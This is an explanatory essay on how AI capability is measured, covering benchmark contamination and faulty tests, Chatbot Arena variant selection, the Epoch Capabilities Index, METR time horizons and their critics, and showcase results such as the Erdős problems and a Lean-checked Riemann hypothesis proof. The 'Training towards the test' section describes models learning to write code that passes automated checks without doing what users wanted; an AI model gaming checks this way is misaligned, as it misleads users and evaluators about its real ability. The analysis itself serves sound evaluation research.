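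Still, the known faults cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose that all 170 passes behind the first score came from sound tasks, and that the later model passed every broken task without deserving it. Even under these assumptions, which are the least favourable to real progress, the success rate on sound tasks would have doubled from 35% to 70%. Contamination could account for part of that increase, and the audit may have missed some faults.

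To find faulty tests, several experts usually read the tasks and the models' answers. They need to read the answers that passed as well as those that failed, because reading only the failures cannot reveal tests that are too lenient. Even a complete fix may not be good enough for the software's maintainers, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates.

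Faults also make a benchmark saturate sooner, which means that top models score so high that it no longer separates them. This often happens at around 90%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was the dominant general benchmark through 2023 and then saturated when frontier models consistently passed that mark. A benchmark with many faulty tasks can saturate at a much lower score. In a 2026 study that Zhu cites, Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, and more often in older ones.

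A flat score on a saturated benchmark is poor evidence that ability has stopped improving. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few items that are still difficult and have not leaked. For top models, results on those items are more informative than the total score.

### The best of many variants

A developer can also improve its score by choosing which model to submit. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, examined the site. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who believe that AGI is mathematically impossible, write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the paper found some developers had privately tested many variants of a model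 and published only the best result. Meta tested the most, with 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would still be partly luck, because each rating depends on a limited sample of votes. Each variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high.

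The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes per variant against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points on an Elo scale, the kind used for chess ratings. The winner would then gain about 13 points from luck, enough to overtake a close rival but far too little to turn an average model into a leader.

Some variants of a model really are better than others, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. The published score then reflects both luck and quality, and customers benefit from the quality if the developer releases the winning variant. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in Arena but released a different model. People who downloaded Llama 4 therefore had no reason to expect the performance that the ranking suggested.

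Both problems are simple to test for. A new round of votes on the winning variant removes the advantage it got from luck, because the new errors are as likely to lower its rating as to raise it. The site can rank the released version separately to find out whether the public got the same model.

### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones. The developers of proprietary models therefore received more data about what voters like and could train their models to appeal to them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

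The same can happen with tests that a computer marks. In much of today's training, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This works best on tasks that are easy to check automatically, such as finding a numerical answer or writing code that passes tests, and benchmark makers prefer these tasks for the same reason. A model can therefore get much better at writing code that passes tests while making little progress at writing code that a colleague could maintain or that does what the user wanted. Such training may contribute to the uneven abilities that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in leading systems, which answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image.

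A score can be inflated even if the model never saw the test. In the GSM1k study, Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having memorised the old problems. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training had passed on information about how to solve them. More generally, they suggested that developers may collect training data similar to a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it.

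Practice can also teach a real skill, just as students learn mathematics from past exam papers. A tester can check how far the skill extends by slightly changing familiar tasks. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, does this with 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Epoch AI* notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote every task from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

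Both models kept about four fifths of their scores, so most of what they had learned carried over. The drop is harder to interpret, because the changed task may be more difficult. A check like the one for GSM1k, in which people attempted both versions, would help to show whether it is.

Gains on other tests of the same ability, preferably from different makers and in different formats, would be better evidence that an improvement has spread. If a new model improves on one coding benchmark and nowhere else, its developer has probably trained it for that benchmark. Zhu proposes a related check for benchmarks themselves, which is to hide the models' scores on one benchmark, predict them from the models' other results, and test whether several underlying abilities predict them better than a single overall score.

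Zhu applied this to an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026, with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on those four, and a set of three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors also did better than the average under the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse under others. The other benchmarks therefore capture most of what the four work-like ones measure, although Zhu stresses that this doesn't show whether any of them predict performance on real professional tasks.

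### The argument from agreement

This overlap is also the best evidence against dismissing benchmarks as gamed. Zhu compared how each pair of the 12 benchmarks ranked the models. The rank correlation averaged 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and it was positive for every pair. The benchmarks cover subjects as different as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. If a developer games one of them, the model should do unusually well on that one and worse on the rest. Gaming alone could produce this much agreement only if developers inflated their scores on most of the benchmarks in a similar order.

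The scores agree partly because newer models tend to beat older ones on almost everything. The single factor that best explained the scores accounted for 74.5% of their shared variation. After Zhu adjusted for release dates, that share fell to 59.6%, so much of the agreement seems to remain among models of similar age. But the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall at all.

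A single carelessly assembled data set can contain the answers to many public tests. ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models across 20 benchmarks, but it lost the lead when the study removed credit for recited answers. Agreement among tests is therefore more convincing when it includes new or private ones, whose answers the data set could not have contained.

Complete agreement about how models rank would not show that the gains are as large as they look, because the ranking stays the same if every developer's scores are inflated by a similar amount. Zhu cites the example of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

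## How large is a jump, and compared with what?

Test results often show which of two models is better without showing how much better it is. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner could be ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale where zero means none of the quantity, as it does for length and duration.

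Calling a model a breakthrough or a plateau makes a claim about how much capability has improved. Progress has slowed if this year's improvement was smaller than last year's, and that comparison needs at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Benchmark percentages don't guarantee this. A rise from 40% to 50% adds as many solved tasks as a rise from 85% to 95%, but the last tasks on a test may be far harder than the middle ones or, as with SWE-bench Verified, broken.

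Training loss is a more exact measure. A language model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means 15.0%. Loss has a true zero (perfect prediction), and it falls smoothly as developers use more computation. But nobody knows how much better at medicine or programming a model becomes when its loss drops by 0.1, and the next drop of 0.1 may bring a larger or smaller improvement. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure much of what developers now add in later training, such as long reasoning and tool use. Most arguments about the size of a jump therefore rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or on METR's time horizons.

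### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI grew out of a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI with researchers from Google DeepMind. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, in the same units. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. α is high when the tasks are about equally hard. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%.

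On the scale in that paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 has 2.51 and GPT-4 has 1.60. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 should score σ(4 × 0.65) = σ(2.6), or 93%, while o3 should score 88% and GPT-4 17%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.8 and the same slope, the three scores should be 35%, 24% and 1%. The capability gap of 0.14 between GPT-5 and o3 therefore produces a difference of 5 percentage points on the first benchmark and 12 on the second. The index is meant to correct for this distortion.

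Researchers know only the scores and have to infer the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to search for the values that best reproduced the scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer so that the remaining models would have enough benchmarks in common.

The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, because the formula predicts the same scores if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between models are therefore meaningless. For example, GPT-5 is 19% above GPT-4 on the public scale and 66% above it on the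 original one.

### From pass rates to hours

METR's time horizon is easier to picture because its unit is working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR converts test runs into hours. METR has 228 software tasks and pays engineers to attempt them, typically about four per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

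The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually eight according to METR (2026), and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The model's ability raises a, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. If a is 4.8 and b is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same curve gives a success rate of 78% on one-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

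Each step adds uncertainty, especially for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous set of tasks. A correction in March then cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon also depends on how success is defined. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis in which requiring four successful runs instead of one cut the 50% horizon by more than half.

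### Gregory Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart, argued in August 2026 that neither measure is a true interval scale. Both get their spacing from a curve the researchers chose. On the ECI's logistic curve, with a slope of 1, raising a score from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and raising it from 50% to 88% takes two. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

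Lewis considers this a minor problem for the ECI, because most sensible curves would give a similar overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The formula also describes success at answering benchmark questions, and even a perfect interval scale for that might not be an interval scale for ability at mathematics or programming.

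Lewis also argues that time horizons, counted in minutes, don't measure capability directly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 73 days later, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. On the ECI, the same update raised the score by 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

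He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult answers a multiplication question a few seconds faster than a child does, but might need weeks with the textbooks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour. Equal steps in ability would then multiply the length of the tasks a person or a model can manage. METR's data fit this idea, because each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. On this account, the steep curve of time horizons and the straight line of the ECI show the same progress on different scales.

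Completing one of METR's eight-hour tasks does not show that a model can do a day's work, because the tasks are unusually tidy. One could still argue that hours are the better label, since employers pay for labour by the hour, and Lewis grants that the horizon might track economic usefulness better than it tracks intelligence.

Lewis also questions the best-known finding from the two measures, that progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. METR's trend became steeper at about the same time, which seems to confirm the acceleration independently.

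But the tests changed in the same period. Developers produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In Epoch's fit, these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly brief single actions, and the rest are longer jobs that require many correct actions in a row. A small gain in reliability per action makes a large difference over a long job, so scores should rise faster once models reach the longer jobs. METR's trend steepens at about that point. Both graphs may therefore bend because of how the researchers assembled the tests.

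Lewis does not claim to have proved this. It is hard to test because reasoning models and reasoning tests appeared at the same time, and a real acceleration would look much the same. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark it checked separately. That fits his account, because WeirdML separates models less sharply than the newer reasoning tests do, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

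He also found that doing better on short tasks can lower a model's horizon on METR's curve. Opus 4.6 had failed some of the short tasks, and when he changed the data so that it passed all of them, its horizon fell by about 25%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on short tasks make it steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR (2026) acknowledges that doing better on very long tasks can similarly lower a model's 80% horizon, and would prefer a more flexible curve.

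### Why Epoch and METR read trends anyway

Ho and colleagues used a single number for simplicity, knowing that it could not capture everything a model does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation. The formula did not use release dates, yet the highest capability estimates rose in a nearly straight line over time. The estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

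The last result supports both sides. Epoch can point out that two groups using different tests largely agree about how models compare, but Lewis would expect that agreement if both scales are transformations of much the same scores. The agreement at least makes it possible to convert differences on one scale to the other. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-5's lead of 0.14 units over o3 corresponds to a time horizon about 1.7 times as long.

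METR defends its trend by arguing that many errors affect all horizons alike. If every horizon were ten times too long, horizons that double every seven months would reach any given length about 23 months later, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth also doesn't depend much on the exact curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give exponential growth. *Think Fast* (2026), a separate study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, similarly found that its individual horizons were noisy but the exponential trend remained when it left out any single model or benchmark.

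METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

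Changing the estimate by a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. The ratio between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 would hardly change, because both estimates would shift together. A claim that horizons doubled in a given period is therefore safer than a claim that a model can do twelve hours of work.

The reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. The reanalysis is also new, and one person did it with code written mostly by AI, so other researchers should repeat it.

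Even if the doubling time is reliable, some doublings take more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily for longer ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's point about intervals. The flat stretch mainly affects models from a few years ago, since today's best have passed that range, but nobody knows whether there is another one among longer tasks.

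Agreement with other tests supports METR's trend less than it seems to. METR has found similar trends in other fields, but a critic objected on Transformer that many of those horizons rest on guesses about how long the tasks take people, and that developers train their models for the same benchmarks. The past trend is also weak evidence that it will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give sharply different forecasts.

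### GPT-5 and the choice of baseline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called it overhyped and underwhelming, and many commentators wondered whether progress had stalled.

The two camps were comparing GPT-5 with different models. On the ECI, GPT-4 has 126.2 points and GPT-5 has 150.0, a gain of almost 24. But OpenAI had released a series of models in between, and the best of them, o3-pro, came out 58 days before GPT-5 and has 147.5 points. GPT-5's 2.5-point lead over o3-pro is within o3-pro's margin of error.

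Admirers could argue that the fair comparison is from one numbered generation to the next, and that OpenAI had released the improvements gradually, so people had got used to most of them before August. Sceptics could reply that calling a model GPT-5 after such a long wait leads people to expect something well beyond what they already have. Anyone who already paid for o3-pro got only a small improvement when GPT-5 came out, however much models had improved since 2023. Each camp was right about its own comparison. The important disagreement was over whether the small step from o3-pro meant that progress was slowing.

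On this index, GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was normal for 58 days of progress, since a rate of 14 points a year would give 2.2. The sceptics still had some evidence for a few months, because the next record, GPT-5 Pro in October, added only 0.3 points and was about 2 points below Epoch's trend line. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December, back on the line. By June 2026, the best score was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, which was 12.5 points above GPT-5's score ten months earlier.

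These results refute the claim that GPT-5 marked a plateau, but they do not show that it was a breakthrough. Its score is within a tenth of a point of Epoch's line. That line was not available at launch, because Epoch drew it in September 2026 from models that include GPT-5 and its successors. The older trend of 6 points a year, extended to August 2025, gives about 138 points, nearly 12 below GPT-5's score. Most of that gap had already appeared with o1 and o3.

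### Deviation from trend

A model's deviation from trend is the difference between its score and the score that earlier progress predicted for its release date. GPT-6 Astra offers a cleaner test than GPT-5 because Epoch fitted its trend line to models released up to June 2026, before Astra came out on 3 September. The previous OpenAI record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 133 days older. At 14 points a year, the expected gain is 14 × 133/365, or 5.1 points. Epoch scored Astra at 167, about 5 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which is close to the expected gain.

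Astra made a huge gain on ARC-AGI-3, but its ECI score was only about what one would expect for its date. The two results are consistent because the index combines many benchmarks, so a large gain on one moves it only a little.

The answer depends on the older model in the comparison:

| Model compared with GPT-6 Astra | ECI | Days before Astra | Astra's gain | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
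|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 133 | about 5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 133 | about 8 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 86 | about 4.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 56 | about 6 | 2.1 |

Astra's gain over GPT-5.5 Pro is about as large as expected, but its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, its direct predecessor, is almost three times as large as expected. Most of that difference arises because Sol scored 2 points below the trend line. The choice of version also matters. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day with scores 3 points apart, which is as much as the whole field gains in two and a half months. A developer can make a launch look stronger by comparing the new model with the ordinary version of an older one.

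Comparing a model with the trend line avoids this choice. The line predicted 165.3 points for 3 September, so Astra was almost 2 points above it. Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record with 90% probability. For that date the range was 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score was well within it. The range is wide enough to also include Claude Fable 5's score from June and a score of 170, which would be more than 8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's.

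AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress in the history of technology, measures a jump in years. It extends the earlier trend to the date of the new result, subtracts the predicted value from the actual one, and divides the difference by the earlier rate of progress per year. Astra's jump is 1.7 points divided by 14 points a year, or about six weeks. GPT-5's jump, measured against the older trend of 6 points a year, is a little under two years. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of ten years or more.

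Lewis's objection applies only partly to this measure. Multiplying every ECI score by ten would multiply both the difference and the rate by ten, so the lead in weeks would stay the same. Converting the whole graph into time horizons would turn the straight line into a steep curve, but Astra would still be six weeks ahead of it. The scale still matters for a record-breaking model, because the model has to be compared with an extension of the trend, and the natural way to extend the trend depends on the scale. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons predicts much longer horizons than one fitted to the horizons in minutes.

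The result also depends on the assumed doubling time. Opus 4.6 arrived 73 days after Opus 4.5. If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 370 minutes. If they double every four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the prediction is about 440. The actual estimate, 719 minutes, is above both, but the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was more than double its estimate, so some of the surprise may be measurement error. The surprise was still large enough to change forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts based on the slower trend, which implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and calls them much too conservative a month after they were made.

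### How the timing of releases distorts the picture

A developer whose models improve by 14 points a year can release one model a year that gains 14 points, or one every eleven weeks that gains about 3. Progress is equally fast either way, but the yearly release looks like a breakthrough, while the more frequent ones look like a plateau. GPT-5 felt like a small step from GPT-4 partly because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

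Gaps between records can also look like stagnation. After Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, no public model beat its ECI score for 86 days, although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and several others were released in that time. By the end of August, the best score was 2.5 points below the trend line, and an observer could have argued that progress had stopped, but Astra set a new record within days.

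Epoch's trend uses only models that set a record when they were released, so weak releases cannot pull it down. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it also favours lucky scores. If several developers release equally capable models in the same month, random error decides which one sets the record, and that record will tend to be a little too high. More frequent releases make this more likely. The effect is probably small compared with 14 points a year, but not compared with the 1 or 2 points by which people often judge a single launch.

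A model's release date is also a poor guide to when its developer first had it. thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as showing a steady pace, but not once METR had added unreleased ones. With those included, METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the newest models are becoming harder to measure.

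Epoch's September line predicts about 168 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174. That range includes both no improvement over GPT-6 Astra and a gain of 7 points in eleven weeks.

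## What do demonstrations and single striking results show?

Measures such as the ECI combine many results, but people often first hear of a new model because of a single remarkable one. A genuine result shows that the model can do the task under at least some conditions, which is why Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath* (2026), calls AI's recent successes in research mathematics an "existence proof". It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and the public rarely knows how many times someone tried.

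Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts and its developer runs it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the developer has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to record. A model that succeeds 90% of the time could produce the same recording. A witness could usually distinguish the two models by watching three more attempts, because the better model would succeed in all three 73% of the time and the worse one would fail all three 94% of the time.

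A 2% success rate can still be valuable if someone can easily check which attempt worked, because they can discard the failures and only the cost of the attempts matters. Without an easy check, they are left with answers that are mostly wrong and may all look equally good. A single success is therefore worth more in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs, than in legal research.

### The Gemini video and Devin's freelance job

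Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures, and the model comments aloud, apparently in real time. In one scene, the person makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors one after another, and Gemini names the game.

Google confirmed to Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, that its staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, rather than video and speech. Google's developer blog showed that for this game, staff had given the model all three hand positions together, asked what the person was doing, and added the hint that it was a game. The video's description mentioned only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

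Google maintained that the answers were real. If so, Gemini could recognise the game from three well-chosen pictures and a hint. But viewers thought they had seen it follow live video and work out for itself what mattered, which is much harder. Telling viewers the number of attempts would not have corrected that impression, because they had misunderstood the task.

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". One of its videos showed Devin taking a job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Devin got a published road-damage detector running, fixed errors and produced a report with sample images. A month later, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job posting. The client had asked for instructions for running the detector on a rented server, and the video did not show Devin delivering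 them. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown did the job in about 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had taken more than six hours.

Cognition had also published a success rate on launch day. On a sample of SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, Devin solved 13.86% of the problems, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. That was a big advance, but Devin still failed about six times out of seven. In January 2025, researchers at Answer.AI reported giving Devin 20 tasks of their own. It succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had no clear result on the other three. This 15% success rate was close to the benchmark result, although the tasks were different and Cognition had kept working on the product.

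### Ten Erdős problems that others had already solved

Four questions help assess a claim that an AI has solved an open problem in mathematics: is the proof correct, is it new, what did people contribute, and how many attempts failed?

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's literature search was useful, since old results can be very hard to find, but it did not produce ten new solutions.

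Later claims held up better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe its solution and two others as a watershed. They also point out that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

Even a correct and new solution doesn't show how often the system failed on other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues did report how many problems they tried. They ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The system resolved nine, or about 2.5%.

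### What FrontierMath Erdős found

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test designed to provide the missing information. Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. A proof or disproof counts only if it passes a Lean check.

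According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, and it solved three more problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
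| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. If Epoch had announced only the cheapest success on each problem, readers would have learned that Astra had settled five significant open questions for less than $1,600. The whole effort cost over $220,000, almost 140 times as much. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra in August, it put the cost at roughly $2,000, but readers could not tell whether that included failed attempts.

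The repeated attempts also show that Astra's successes were not all lucky, since it solved problems 74 and 126 every time. Astra may also be able to solve some of the problems it failed, because Epoch ran it on most of them only two to five times. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail twice in a row 44% of the time and five times in a row 13% of the time.

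Requiring a proof in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. The original solution to the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Bloom fixed the list in advance, so it also helps in assessing results from outside the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A list of 700 successes doesn't show how many problems were attempted, but nobody chose these 68 because an AI had solved them. A quarter of them were solved within about two months, although the count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost.

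A success may also reflect someone's decision to try a problem more than any new ability in the model. One of Astra's ten August results was about the existence of nonsofic groups, a question in algebra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reprinted a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing that a proof exists is a substantial hint, so this doesn't show that the models are equally capable, but at least part of Astra's achievement was already within reach of older ones.

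### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and many consider it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper.

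The evidence that the proof is correct is very strong. Eight days earlier, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

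The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four within a day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints, explains how. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

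Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions one that briefly let Lean accept a false disproof of another famous conjecture that summer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Anthropic listed its shares in the week of the announcement, but nobody has to trust the company to accept the proof.

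"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than this. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the result to a broader family of functions. The proof of the extension compiles, but it assumes three outside results as axioms, whereas Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, someone still had to confirm that the assumed axioms match the published theorems.

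Nobody had published a complete proof before, so Alpöge's is new in the sense that mattered for the ten Erdős problems. An unfinished 900-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and using a different approach, became public on the same day. It is less clear how many new ideas Alpöge's proof contains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded in the first days that the proof was too long and rough to tell.

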